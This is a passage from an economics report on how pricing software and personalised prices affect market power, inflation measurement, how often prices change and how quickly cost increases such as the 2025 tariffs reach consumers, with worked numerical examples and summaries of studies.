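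If margins in other industries also rise only when competing sellers both use the software, as in petrol, they could stay flat for years while adoption spreads and then rise quickly. If 20% of stations adopted independently of one another, both stations would have the software in only 4% of two-station markets. At 80% adoption, both would have it in 64%. Real stations don't adopt independently, because brands push the software to many of them at once, but the average effect on margins would still lag behind adoption at first. A small effect today is therefore weak evidence that the effect will stay small.

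The petrol and rental results should not be applied to the whole economy. Economists chose these industries because prices were on record and people already suspected collusion, so the effects are probably larger than in a typical industry. Petrol is nearly identical from one station to the next, German law makes every price public within minutes, and opening a new station takes years. Rental software pools data from competing landlords, which a shop's own pricing program doesn't do. The results are most relevant to local markets where a few sellers can see each other's prices or use the same software vendor, and are a poor guide to an online marketplace where a new seller can undercut everyone within a day.

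## Personalised prices and the difficulty of measuring inflation

An online shop can use what it knows about logged-in customers to charge some more than others. This gives it a source of market power that doesn't depend on its rivals' software. Personalised pricing also makes inflation harder to measure, since statisticians have traditionally recorded the shelf price, which may not be what customers pay.

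### How a seller estimates what a customer will pay

Nobody can observe willingness to pay, so sellers infer it from behaviour. Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, describe how they did this for a large American home-decor retailer that emails its customers a daily coupon for 10, 12, 15, 17 or 20% off an order. They used 90 days of records on 360,000 customers to estimate the chance that a given customer would buy on a given day:

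chance of buying = σ(*α* + (*v* − 0.15) × *β*)

Here *v* is the discount, *α* is how ready the customer is to buy with a 15% coupon, and *β* is how strongly a bigger discount would tempt them. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model estimates *α* and *β* from 61 pieces of data, mostly about the customer's recent behaviour.

Suppose two customers are each considering a $100 order. The first has a 1% chance of buying with a 10% coupon and a 1.05% chance with a 20% coupon. The retailer's expected revenue is 90 cents with the small coupon and 84 cents with the large one, so it sends the small one. The second customer has a 0.5% chance of buying with the small coupon and a 1% chance with the large one. Expected revenue is then 45 cents and 80 cents, so the retailer sends the large one. If both customers buy, the first, who needs less persuading, pays $10 more for the same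 order.

Customers responded most to a larger discount if they had recently clicked on emails, visited their shopping cart or used coupons. Those who had received a large coupon in the past week responded less, so the program tended to send them a smaller one next.

*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites work by Shiller showing that browsing history alone is a good guide to what people will pay. It adds a newer source of information, the AI agent that shops on a customer's behalf. If the agent faithfully acts like its owner, the way it shops can reveal the owner's budget, even to a seller with no data on that person.

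### One price against two

An online shop sells a lamp that costs it 10 euros, and four customers are interested. If the shop has to charge them all the same, its most profitable price is 40 euros. It would earn less at 50, when only Anna and Ben would buy, or at 28, when all four would.

Now suppose the shop can tell customers who rarely use coupons (Anna and Ben) from those who often do (Clara and David). Its best prices are 50 for the first pair and 28 for the second. The last column shows what would happen if it knew exactly what each person would pay.

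| | Would pay up to | One price | Two prices | Four prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Ben | 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Clara | 40 | 40 | 28 | 40 |
| David | 28 | doesn't buy | 28 | 28 |
| Average price paid | | 40 | 39 | 44.50 |
| Shop's profit | | 90 | 116 | 138 |
| Customers' surplus | | 30 | 22 | 0 |

With two prices, Anna and Ben pay 10 euros more, Clara pays 12 less and David can buy a lamp for the first time. The average price falls slightly, but the customers are worse off as a group because the shop keeps more of what the lamps are worth to them. With four prices, the average rises well above the original 40 euros. More precise data can therefore raise or lower the average price. In Adams and colleagues' model of a firm learning about demand, total sales stay the same, so there are no customers like David.

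David gains nothing by buying the lamp, because he pays exactly what it is worth to him. An opinion piece in The Sling makes the same point with the example of a dozen eggs. In practice, sellers have only rough estimates of what each buyer would pay, and many new buyers would pay somewhat less than their limit.

Estimates from real customers show a similar split. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) tested random prices on the customers of a large digital firm, fitted a demand model and checked its predictions in a second experiment. Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Over 60% of customers gained, but total consumer surplus fell, by 23% in the working-paper version. The firm had been charging too little to maximise its profit, and moving to the best single price raised profit by 55%, so software that only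 corrected the standard price would have added more profit than personalisation did.

Market power also mattered more than personal data in a study of Liftago, a taxi platform in Prague, which Buchholz, Doval and colleagues summarise in *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* (Microeconomic Insights). Drivers bid for each trip, and riders choose among the bids. The researchers used 1.9 million ride requests from 2016 to 2018 to estimate how each rider weighed price against waiting time, then simulated other ways of setting fares.

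In simulations, the platform's profit nearly tripled and riders' surplus fell by a third when it set one price for each trip instead of using the auction. Personalising that price raised its profit by a further 8% and cut riders' surplus by another 2 to 3%. About 62.5% of riders gained from personalisation and average fares fell slightly, but the riders who cared least about price and waiting lost roughly half their surplus. The simulations assume that drivers would stay on the platform even though the single price cut their profits by 75%.

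### When a rival has the same data

The lamp shop had no competitors. Suppose instead that two shops, A and B, sell the lamp to 400 customers, who will each buy one. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and the extra amount they would pay to buy from their preferred shop is spread evenly from 0 to 20 euros. If each shop charges all its customers the same price, both charge 30 euros.

If both shops know every customer's preference, they compete for each customer separately. Shop B will cut its price to its cost of 10 euros to win one of A's customers. A can therefore charge 22 euros to a customer who would pay 12 euros extra to use A, but at any higher price the customer would switch to B. Prices now run from 10 to 30 euros, and only the most loyal customers pay as much as before.

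| | Average price at A | Average price at B | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither personalises | 30 | 30 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Only A personalises | 25 | 20 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| Both personalise | 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In the middle row, B posts its price first and A then makes each customer an offer. A gains by personalising its prices, and B then does better by personalising too, so both end up with half their original profit. But while only A has the data, a quarter of customers pay more than 30, and some pay 40.

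CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, defends personalised pricing with a version of this argument by the economists Armstrong and Vickers. The argument is sound when rivals have similar data but different pricing programs, and customers can easily compare offers. The model in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) shows that consumers lose as two firms' algorithms become more alike, because the firms more often quote a customer the same price. If one shop's program overestimates what a customer will pay, the customer can try a shop that uses a different program, but this doesn't help if that program makes the same mistake.

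A firm with a data advantage can also hurt sellers in other markets. *Monopolistic personalized pricing with a data advantage and cross-market harm* (Matsushima, 2026) models two monopolies whose customers have one budget for both products. The firm with the data sells more, which leaves customers less money for the other firm's product. If budgets are tight enough, the total benefit to firms and customers falls. In the opinion article *The Political Economy of Widespread Algorithmic Retail Price Discrimination*, the economic consultant Ecer (2026) expects a similar effect across the economy, with more spending on housing and health care pushing down prices elsewhere. If so, personalised pricing could change what people pay for particular things without raising the general price level much.

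### What companies have been found doing

FTC (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, used documents from six companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard, McKinsey and the software firm Revionics. The six companies had at least 250 clients in total, from grocers to clothing shops. Some tools set prices for groups of stores, while others chose promotions for individuals. The suppliers claimed that their tools raised revenue by 2 to 5% and margins by 1 to 4%.

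The study is better evidence of what the tools can do than of how shops use them. Many of its examples are hypothetical. In one, a shop infers that a parent who chooses fast delivery for infant formula is in a hurry and cares less about price. Several suppliers denied that their tools set individual prices. The commissioners voted 3–2 to let the staff publish, and Andrew Ferguson objected in his dissent that the staff had not yet established any effect on prices.

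The clearest evidence of shoppers seeing different prices comes from the American grocery delivery service Instacart. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), from the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, reports five tests run with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union in September 2025. In each test, volunteers filled identical baskets from the same store at the same moment. Of the 437 participants, 193 supplied usable data. About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals differed by about 7%.

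Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a household of four $1,200 a year. That would require the household to get the most expensive basket every time while others got the cheapest, which is unlikely if the prices were random, as they may well have been. Age, income, race and gender did not explain who saw which price, though a sample this small could have missed a modest effect. Instacart said that it assigned customers to the price tests at random and used no personal data. Retailers were therefore probably using the tests to learn how customers respond to price, and not yet to charge each customer differently. Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, according to the Associated Press article *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

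The home-decor retailer tailored its coupons to individual customers. In May and June 2024 it randomly divided 20 million customers between this new program and its old one. Over 11 days the new program brought in 4.5% more revenue and 5.6% more profit. It sent about 12% more of the 12%-off coupons, but revenue from orders that used them tripled, which suggests they went to people who would have bought anyway. The old program already gave different discounts to different groups, so the gain came from targeting customers more finely. Baek and colleagues do not report how the customers fared, and 11 days is too short to show whether people learn to wait for a better coupon.

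### Personal discounts and personal list prices

The lamp shop could quote Clara a price of 28, or it could post a price of 50 for everyone and email her a coupon for 22. She pays the same either way, but with a posted price every customer can see the most that the shop will charge, because a discount can only lower it.

The protection is weak if the shop raises its posted price first, as it did here, from 40 to 50. Anna and Ben then pay more because they don't get a coupon. The FTC study describes a hypothetical pharmacy that leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they are likely to buy anyway.

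Most documented personalisation takes the form of discounts, including loyalty-card discounts, the main form in Britain. The stated size of a discount can be misleading. Groundwork Collaborative found a bottle of ketchup that cost every shopper $4.99, while the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

### What a monthly price check misses

Britain's consumer prices index (CPI) has relied on collectors who record the prices of a sample of products once a month. If a hotel room costs £100 on the day of one visit, £140 the following week and £100 again on the next visit, the index shows no change. Savagar and colleagues conclude that such sampling understates how often and how much prices move. Over many products and months, however, the collectors should record high and low prices about equally often, so frequent price changes mostly make the index noisier.

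Personal discounts can bias a price index, because a price collector who isn't a customer never sees them. If a lamp shop replaces a single price of 40 with a posted price of 50 and personal coupons, and the average price paid falls to 39, the collector records a 25% increase even though customers pay 2.5% less on average. The error can also go the other way. If the shop keeps its posted price at 50 but sends fewer coupons each year, customers pay more on average and the index doesn't change.

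### Britain's move to supermarket till data

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) began using supermarkets' scanner data, which record what customers bought in shops and online, in the inflation figures it published in March 2026. For about half of the grocery market, some 300 million price points a month replace the 25,000 prices that collectors used to gather. The new data cover three weeks of each month, whereas collectors recorded prices at a single point in the month. Collectors still cover the other half of the market.

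For measuring personalised prices, the main benefit of the data is that they include loyalty-card and multi-buy discounts. The ONS used to leave these out because it didn't know how many shoppers received them, but it now has the average price paid for each product. Mike Hardie of the ONS told The Grocer that the index now uses the price paid at the till instead of the shelf price.

Counting loyalty-card discounts doesn't by itself lower measured inflation, but a change in the share of buyers who use them can. Suppose a jar of coffee costs £4, or £3 with a loyalty card, and half of buyers use the card, so the average price is £3.50. If both prices stay the same but the share using the card rises to 70%, the average falls to £3.30. Price collectors who recorded only the £4 shelf price would miss this drop of almost 6%.

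Products also come and go, so the ONS can't follow a fixed list. To compare two months, it calculates the price change through each of the other months in a 25-month window and averages the results. Each step uses the products on sale in both of the months it compares.

The ONS estimated how the change would have affected past inflation, although it will not revise the published figures. Between January 2019 and June 2025, annual CPI inflation would have been 0.03 percentage points lower on average. The average hides a change of direction:

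| Year | Effect on annual CPI inflation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | +0.03 |
| 2021 | +0.04 |
| 2022 | −0.07 |
| 2023 | −0.09 |
| 2024 | −0.06 |
| 2025, to June | +0.01 |

Lombardelli and Patel give the same 0.03 points, but for the period from January 2022. The yearly figures imply an average of about 0.06 points from then on. Lombardelli and Patel also write that inflation would have been about 0.1 points higher in months when food prices were rising especially fast, but the ONS figures show that it would have been lower in 2022 and 2023, when food inflation was highest.

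Even 0.09 points is small for the whole index, but groceries make up only 12 to 15% of it, so the same effect amounts to 0.6 to 0.75 points of grocery inflation. Households that spend much of their income on food would notice an increase of that size.

The ONS suggests that shops offered fewer promotions early in the pandemic, which pushed up the prices people paid. It also suggests that shoppers later used loyalty discounts more and switched to products whose prices were rising more slowly. It can't separate these causes from the effects of its new method. The table therefore doesn't measure how AI pricing affects inflation, but it shows that discounts can make shelf prices misleading for years.

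Scanner data still don't record who paid what. In the lamp example, the average price fell from 40 to 39 partly because David started buying. The three existing customers now pay 42.67 on average, 6.7% more than before. An index based on average prices would record a price fall that most of them did not get. The ONS also publishes separate cost indices for different types of household, but Lombardelli and Patel attribute the gaps between households mainly to differences in what they buy. Outside groceries, a price collector would still not see emailed coupons like the home-decor retailer's.

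### Why the Bank of England sets hotels and air fares aside

The Bank of England watches a measure of "core services" inflation that leaves out hotels and air fares, because software changes their prices so often. If hotels made up 3% of a services index and a big concert pushed room rates up by 20% on the day of the price check, the index would rise by 0.6% that month and fall back the next. Interest rates work too slowly to offset such a brief rise, and the Bank would learn nothing from it about where inflation was heading.

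Lombardelli and Patel call this a relatively simple approach and accept that it has a drawback. Prices that adjust quickly may also be the first to react to a lasting rise in costs or demand, so some of the jumps that the Bank removes may be early signs of such a rise. The ONS has tried to improve the hotel figures, and planned to change how it samples overnight stays in the same month that it introduced the scanner data.

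Leaving out two categories is manageable, but theme parks have begun to price the way hotels do, and other services may follow. If the Bank dropped each service that switched, the core measure would gradually narrow to cover only firms that still set prices the old way.

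## How often prices now change

British hotels change their prices more often than they used to. American retailers also began to do so in the 2010s, and European shops did in 2022. Firms may reprice more often because pricing software makes it cheaper or because inflation is high. Technology better explains the increases among the hotels and American retailers, while inflation explains most of the European rise, which had largely faded by 2024.

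### Frequency and the life of a price

The frequency of price changes is the share of prices that differ from the previous check. The average life of a price is 1 divided by this frequency, so if 8% of prices change each month, a price lasts 12.5 months on average.

The average life of a price can fall a lot even if most sellers don't change how often they reprice. Suppose ten shops of equal size each change 8% of their prices a month. If one buys software and starts changing 80% while the others continue as before, the average frequency rises to 15.2% and the average life falls to 6.6 months.

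*Monitoring food price changes in the euro area in real time* (Gautier and Prades, 2025) analysed 63 million prices that the European Central Bank (ECB) copied from supermarket websites in Germany, France, Italy and Spain between April 2022 and December 2024. Food prices lasted about four months on average, excluding temporary changes. But the average was under three months for almost a quarter of products and over ten months for another quarter.

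Many prices lasted exactly six months or a year, and Gautier and Prades think this may be because contracts set the dates for revising prices. Better software won't make a price change sooner if a shop has agreed to hold it until January.

### What sales do to the figures

Suppose a jar of coffee has a regular price of £4 all year but sells for £3 one week in every four. Somebody who checks weekly records two changes every four weeks, one down and one up, so prices seem to last two weeks on average. Somebody who checks every fourth week, always when the jar costs £4, records no changes.

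Economists often report the frequency of price changes with and without temporary ones. Gautier and Prades treat a change as temporary if the price returns to its old level in less than three weeks. They found that about 9.8% of food prices changed in an average week, or 6.0% excluding temporary changes. *Consumer price-setting behaviour* (Martins and Quelhas, 2026) found that about one in four food prices in Portugal changed each month, or one in five excluding temporary changes.

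Removing sales from the data makes sense for studying how costs affect prices, but it can hide the effects of pricing software. If a program raises a price for a busy weekend and lowers it again on Monday, the three-week rule deletes the change. Keeping such changes in the data mixes them with ordinary promotions. Neither series isolates market-responsive pricing, and the one without sales, which most of the long-run studies use, probably understates it.

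### American retailers and online competition

The average time an American retail price stays fixed roughly halved over a decade, according to work by the economist Alberto Cavallo cited by Savagar and colleagues. Cavallo's work is about large retailers competing with Amazon. Savagar and colleagues, writing in 2026, call this period the past decade, but Cavallo's paper dates from 2019, so the decade had ended by that year.

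American inflation was low for nearly all of that decade, so it is unlikely to have caused the change. The decade also ended before ChatGPT existed, when AI pricing jobs were still rare, so pressure from Amazon and the simpler repricing tools of the time are more likely causes than learning algorithms. As in the example of the ten shops, a small group of very active sellers could account for much of the halving.

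Online prices also change more often than prices in shops, according to work by Gorodnichenko and others that Savagar and colleagues cite. If so, prices become more flexible as customers move online, even if no seller changes its prices more often than before.

The European evidence is more mixed. Strasser, Wieland and colleagues, in *E-commerce and price setting*, find that the relation between online and shop prices depends partly on how goods are delivered and how mature the online market is. For groceries, the gap in how often online and shop prices change looks small. If 6% of online food prices change each week, and the changes fall on products at random, about 24% change at least once a month. Among the prices behind Portugal's official index, the figure is one in five. The countries differ, and the online data begin during an inflation surge, so the true gap could be even smaller.

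### British hotels

British hotels show the clearest long-run change. Lombardelli and Patel report that about 15% of hotel rates differed from the previous month's in 2005, and about 80% do today. Dividing 1 by these shares suggests that a rate lasted nearly seven months on average in 2005 and lasts five weeks now. The five-week estimate is probably far too long, because monthly checks miss the changes in between.

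Inflation can't explain why hotel prices now change more often. Lombardelli and Patel compare hotels with other services, leaving out air fares and catering, where dynamic pricing is also common. The share of those other prices that changed each month stayed low and stable from 2005 to 2025, despite the same national inflation. The comparison also removes the effect of the VAT changes of 2008, 2010 and 2011, which made many firms reprice at once.

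It is less certain that the rise reflects software responding to demand, because some of it may come from more detailed price lists. Price collectors have to check the rate for a different night each month, since the previous month's night has passed. If a hotel published a separate rate for every night of the year each January, collectors would record a price change in most months even if the hotel never revised those rates.

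Hotel prices nevertheless kept pace with those of other services, so Lombardelli and Patel think hotels use the technology more to manage capacity than to raise prices. But software may have pushed rates up while something else, such as competition from holiday lets, held them down.

An index of advertised rates could also miss part of a price rise. Suppose a hotel replaces a flat rate of £100 with £80 on quiet nights and £120 on busy ones, and half its nights are busy. The average advertised rate is still £100, but if the hotel sells 40 rooms on each quiet night and 80 on each busy one, guests pay an average of £106.67 per room.

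### Why inflation makes firms reprice

Even a firm with no pricing software will reprice more often when its costs are rising quickly. Economists call this state-dependent pricing. A firm that has to pay something to change a price keeps one that is roughly right until the gap between it and the best price becomes too expensive.

Suppose a shop with paper labels raises a price only when it is 6% too low, while a shop with pricing software does so at 2%. The table shows how long a price lasts in each shop if costs rise steadily.

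| | Costs rise 2% a year | Costs rise 12% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Paper labels, reprices at a 6% gap | 3 years | 6 months |
| Software, reprices at a 2% gap | 1 year | 2 months |

Both software and inflation make shops change prices more often. When inflation falls from 12% to 2%, a shop without software goes back to changing its prices every three years, but a shop that bought software in the meantime keeps changing them more often and by smaller amounts. In practice, prices also change for many other reasons, such as a rival's offer or a supplier's discount, and about two in five regular price changes in the euro-area supermarkets were cuts.

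Firms changed prices noticeably more often when inflation rose sharply in 2021. Older models often assume that firms reprice on a schedule or at random, regardless of their costs, which would imply almost no change in frequency.

### What happened in the euro area from 2021 to 2024

*Consumer price stickiness in the euro area during an inflation surge*, by Gautier, Conflitti and colleagues, measures how often prices changed from 2010 to 2024, using nearly 190 million prices from nine countries' official indices and excluding sales. Before 2020, the share of prices that changed each month was stable at about 8.2%. It averaged about 12% in 2022 and peaked at 15.7% in January 2023. The average life of a price therefore fell from about a year to eight months in 2022, and briefly to just over six.

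The January peak may be partly seasonal, since many service firms revise their prices at the start of the year. The 2022 average is a fairer comparison, and it is still almost 50% above the old level. The frequency of price changes rose most for food, to 7 percentage points above its 2019 average, compared with increases of 3 to 3.5 points each for other goods and for services.

By 2024 the frequency was close to its old level for food and other goods. Services remained about 2 points above theirs.

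Firms were mostly making more price increases, not larger ones. Increases made up about two-thirds of price changes before the pandemic and 82% in 2022. If every change were 8%, up or down, that shift alone would raise the average change from 2.7% to 5.1%. In the actual data, the average rose from 1.5% to 5.5%, while the typical increase and the typical cut hardly changed in size.

Two further results link the extra price changes to costs. Products that depend more on imported energy changed price more often in 2022 and 2023, but not in 2020 or 2021. Pricing software seems unlikely to have spread in that pattern. Gautier and colleagues also estimated how far each price was from where it should have been, using the average of newly changed prices for similar products as a rough guide. The larger the gap, the more likely the shop was to change the price. This held in all nine countries and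 all the main sectors, though the link was weaker for services.

Inflation can respond strongly to a shock even when most prices don't change, because the prices that do change tend to be the ones furthest from their target, according to an ECB summary of research on price setting. The frequency of price changes is therefore an incomplete measure of how flexible prices are. Gautier and colleagues calculate with a simple model that peak inflation would have been about one percentage point lower if frequency had stayed at its pre-pandemic level. The actual peak was over 10%, so even a large rise in frequency accounted for only a small part of it.

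### Temporary price changes did not fall back

The supermarket website data show in more detail how the frequency of price changes fell, but they start in April 2022, so they have no baseline from before the surge. The last row of the table is the difference between the two rows above it.

| Share of food prices changing in an average week | April 2022 to March 2023 | April 2023 to December 2024 |
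|---|---|---|
| All changes | 11.2% | 9.5% |
| Without temporary changes | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Temporary changes (difference) | 2.6 points | 4.0 points |

Regular price changes became more than a third less frequent once food inflation subsided, as state-dependent pricing would predict. Temporary price changes became about 50% more common. This second estimate is rough because it subtracts regular changes from all changes, and a shop can change a regular price during a promotion.

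The simplest explanation is that supermarkets brought back promotions once their costs stopped rising. But a pricing program that changes prices for a few days at a time would produce the same pattern. If software did change how European supermarkets set prices in these years, the effect is more likely to appear in temporary price changes than in regular ones, which inflation explains well.

The frequency and size of price changes also differ widely between countries. Excluding temporary changes, 9.0% of food prices in the Spanish online supermarkets changed each week, and the average increase and the average cut were both about 8%. In Germany only 4.6% changed each week, but by about 15%. One would expect sellers that can reprice cheaply to make frequent, small changes. The data cover only three retailers in each country, though, so the gap may reflect the habits of one or two chains.

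### Electronic shelf labels

The evidence that electronic shelf labels lead to more frequent price changes comes from the gift shops that Spann and colleagues studied. Those shops had rarely changed prices before, so they are a poor guide to supermarkets.

The euro-area figures suggest that labels have only a modest effect on supermarkets' regular prices. Labels are already widespread in continental Europe, but after inflation fell, food prices there went back to changing about as often as in the 2010s. If labels alone led shops to reprice much more often, prices should have kept changing more frequently. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't compare shops with and without labels.

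Many shoppers worry more about paying extra at busy times. The gift shops' weekly limits on price changes left little room for a different price at lunchtime. Supermarkets also have a practical reason to be cautious about changing prices during the day, because a customer may pick up a yoghurt at €2 and find that it costs €2.30 at the till. Repricing overnight avoids that argument.

None of the standard statistics would reveal a shop that charged more between five and seven every evening. Official collectors usually record a price once a month, the ECB's program reads websites instead of shelves, and the three-week rule would delete such a change. The scanner data that Britain's statisticians now receive are weekly. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need till records with the time of each sale, from the same shops before and after the labels went up. So New Jersey's one-year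 pause on new labels will begin without good evidence from these sources on whether the feared price rises happen.

### Separating software from inflation

The timing, direction and size of price changes can help to distinguish the two causes, as can the kinds of firm that make them.

| | If inflation is the cause | If software is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| When inflation falls | Frequency falls back | Frequency stays high |
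| Direction of changes | Mostly increases | Increases and cuts |
| Size of each change | About the same | Smaller |
| Where frequency rises most | Products whose costs jumped | Firms that adopted the software |

The euro-area surge matches the inflation column on every row, except that services have been slow to return to normal. Gautier and colleagues attribute this to wages, which were still rising in 2023 and 2024, and to the weaker link between services prices and the size of the gap. Software is another possible cause, because market-responsive pricing is spreading in services such as theme parks. The British comparison supports the wage explanation, since repricing outside hotels, air fares and catering stayed low throughout. But the British and euro-area figures cover different services, and direct evidence would have to come from service firms that are known to have adopted pricing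 software on particular dates.

British hotels match the software column in the first row, and also in the last row if hotels count as the adopters. Lombardelli and Patel do not give the size or direction of the price changes, which would help show whether hotels are adjusting to demand or just raising rates more often.

Inflation is again a possible cause of more frequent price changes. Retail-News' *Teuerung* (2026) reports that euro-area prices were 3.7% higher in November than a year earlier, with energy up 18.1% and unprocessed food up 5.1%. The ECB is still studying daily supermarket prices, the subject of Wieland's *Catching the repricing wave* (2026). A rise in the overall frequency of price changes this winter could come from higher energy costs or from pricing software, which more firms plan to adopt. A better test would compare firms that use the same amount of energy, with and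 without the software, and check whether those with it also make more price cuts.

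## How much of a cost increase reaches customers, and how quickly

A seller that changes its prices often can pass on a cost increase sooner, but it may not pass on more of it. Pricing software makes price changes less expensive, which speeds up pass-through, but it can also weaken competition, which often reduces the share of the increase that reaches customers.

### Competing shops and a single owner

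The two headphone shops have had no costs until now. Suppose their supplier starts charging both of them 3 euros a pair. Each shop's most profitable price is then 3 euros plus a quarter of its rival's price, as before, plus half of the new cost. Both shops end up charging 6 euros instead of 4, so customers pay two-thirds of the new cost.

A monopolist who owned both shops would raise the price from 6 to 7.50, passing on only half of the cost increase. When competing shops face the same increase, each can raise its price more safely because its rival's price rises too, which sends some customers back. The monopolist gains nothing this way because customers who switch between the two shops were already its own.

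| | Price with no cost | Price with a cost of 3 | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shops set prices together | 4.00 | 6.00 | 67% |
| Slow shop, facing a fast rival | 4.29 | 6.21 | 64% |
| Fast shop, replying to the slow one | 4.07 | 6.05 | 66% |
| One owner, or a perfect cartel | 6.00 | 7.50 | 50% |

A speed advantage like the one Brown and MacKay describe therefore raises prices without changing pass-through much, while collusion cuts pass-through noticeably. Even with lower pass-through, customers still pay the monopolist 1.50 more than they pay the competing shops.

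Sometimes a cost rises for only one seller, as when a tariff applies to imports. If only one of the two competing shops pays the extra 3 euros, it raises its price by 1.60 euros. The other shop raises its price by 40 cents, although its costs have not changed.

### How the shape of demand can reverse the result

The headphone shops face straight-line demand, in which every extra euro on the price loses the same number of sales. Customers then become more sensitive to price, in percentage terms, as the price rises, so sellers absorb part of a cost increase. Other kinds of demand give different answers. For a monopolist whose cost per unit doesn't depend on how much it sells,

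pass-through = 1 / (2 − *k*), where *k* = *Q* × *Q*″ / (*Q*′)²

Here *Q* is the quantity sold at the current price, *Q*′ is the slope of demand and *Q*″ is how fast that slope changes as the price rises. The higher *k* is, the more the fall in sales slows as the price rises.

| Demand | *k* | Monopolist's pass-through |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 50% |
| Each extra euro loses the same percentage of sales | 1 | 100% |
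| Constant elasticity of 4 | 1.25 | 133% |
| Constant elasticity of 2 | 1.5 | 200% |

Under perfect competition, price equals cost, so pass-through is 100% whatever the shape of demand. Market power lowers pass-through when demand is linear and raises it when the elasticity of demand is constant. In the constant-elasticity case, if software led a group of sellers to price jointly and the elasticity they faced fell from 4 to 2, an extra euro of cost would add 2 euros to the price instead of 1.33.

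Personalised pricing also affects how much of a cost increase reaches customers. A monopolist that already charges each customer the most that person would pay cannot pass on any of the increase without losing the sale. But when two shops both know every customer's preferences, as in the lamp example, each shop's price depends on its rival's cost, so if both shops' costs rise by 5 euros, every price rises by 5 euros. In the model by Adams and colleagues, half of a cost increase reaches each customer, however much the firm has learned about them.

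### How quickly prices catch up

Suppose a random quarter of all prices is reset every three months. After a year, 32% of prices (0.75⁴) have not been reset, so 68% have. If software raises the share reset each quarter to 40%, 87% are reset at least once within the year.

The next table applies both rates to many towns, each with two headphone shops, after the shops' cost for a pair of headphones rises by 3 euros. The shops compete and reprice slowly in one group of towns, while in the other they set prices as a single owner would and reprice quickly.

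| Time since the cost rose | Average price rise, competing and slow | Average price rise, colluding and fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 months | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 1 year | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| 2 years | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| Eventually | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The software would appear to increase pass-through if measured after six months, but to reduce it if measured after two years. Studies therefore have to follow prices long enough to tell a faster response from a larger one.

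The table leaves out two opposing effects. Prices furthest from their target tend to change first, which speeds up the overall adjustment. But a shop that reprices before its rival has a reason to raise its price only part of the way, which slows it down. While the rival still charges 4 euros, the shop's best price is 5.50, and it goes to 6 only once the rival has raised its price too. Faster repricing by one seller therefore helps others reach their full increase sooner.

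### Online shops, exchange rates and petrol

Most field evidence on speed comes from comparing online prices with prices elsewhere. Savagar and colleagues cite work by Gorodnichenko and Talavera, and by Alberto Cavallo, which found that online prices responded more strongly to changes in exchange rates and petrol prices and reached their new level sooner. The size of the effect varied with brand loyalty, the number of competitors and the cost of entry for new firms.

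However, selling online is only a rough stand-in for using pricing software, because online customers can also compare sellers more easily, and that alone would increase pass-through. If the headphone shops' products were nearly interchangeable, with almost every customer who left one shop going to the other, close to 100% of a shared cost increase would reach the price even without software. Competition could therefore explain why the response was larger, and easier repricing could explain why it was quicker.

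The German petrol study cannot settle whether pricing software changes how much of a cost increase reaches customers, or how quickly. It classified stations as software users partly because they had begun to react differently to jumps in the price of crude oil, so finding that software users react differently would prove little.

### What the 2025 tariffs revealed about speed

Economists could study the 2025 tariffs as a cost increase of known date and size. The average rate set by law on American imports rose from about 3% in January to 16% in September. Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez (2025), in *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs*, followed the daily prices of 359,104 products at five large American retailers. Within days of the announcement on 4 March, imported goods cost about 2% more. Most of those goods must have entered the country before the tariff applied, so retailers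 were raising prices in anticipation.

After that first jump, prices rose gradually. By October imported goods cost 6.2% more than their earlier trend implied, while importers were paying an average tariff of 23.8%. Prices of domestic goods had risen by 3.6%, and those of goods competing directly with taxed imports moved almost in step with import prices. The retailers evidently could change prices within days, but the researchers attribute the slow climb to uncertainty about how long the tariffs would last, a kind of delay that software does little to remove.

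Canada put a 25% tariff on many American goods in March 2025 and removed most of it in September. *The Price Impact of Canadian Retaliatory Tariffs* (Cavallo, Kostyshyna and colleagues, 2026) compares taxed products with unrelated Canadian ones. By mid-June, the taxed products cost 6% more, about a quarter of the tariff. Almost all of the rise came from more frequent price increases, not larger ones.

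How much of Canada's tariff retailers passed on to customers depended more on the retailer than on the type of product. At an appliance chain, prices of taxed goods went from 0.4% below their expected level on 1 April to 7% above it two days later, after the United States announced its worldwide tariffs. Canada's tariff had already been in force for a month, so the chain was probably revising its view of how long the dispute would last. Grocery chains changed prices more gradually. Pricing software might lead retailers to react as quickly as the appliance chain did, but the study doesn't sort retailers by the technology they use.

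Retailers also seem to have raised prices more slowly because they worried about customers' reactions. Two of the Canadian chains put a "Tariffed" label on only some of their taxed products. Prices rose faster and further on the labelled products, and the researchers found no clear rise on the rest. Retailers may be less afraid to raise prices when they can explain why, regardless of what their software can do.

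Raw comparisons between fast and slow pricers are less useful because the companies differ in other ways. CRE Daily's *Amazon Prices Surge Amid Retail Tariff Impact* cites figures from the data company DataWeave showing that average prices rose 12.8% at Amazon, 5.3% at Walmart and 5.5% at Target in 2025. Amazon reprices much faster than most shops, but it also relies heavily on outside sellers, who had fewer ways to absorb the tariffs.

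Some of the delay occurs before a cost reaches the retailer at all. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026), in *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-through into Consumer Prices*, estimate that a 10% tariff on all imports would raise the prices of consumer goods by 2.6%. They split the increase into three parts:

- 1.7 points come from imported consumer goods, whose prices at the border rise within a month.
- 0.8 points come from American producers that use imported parts and materials.
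- 0.2 points come from American producers that can charge more because competing imports cost more.

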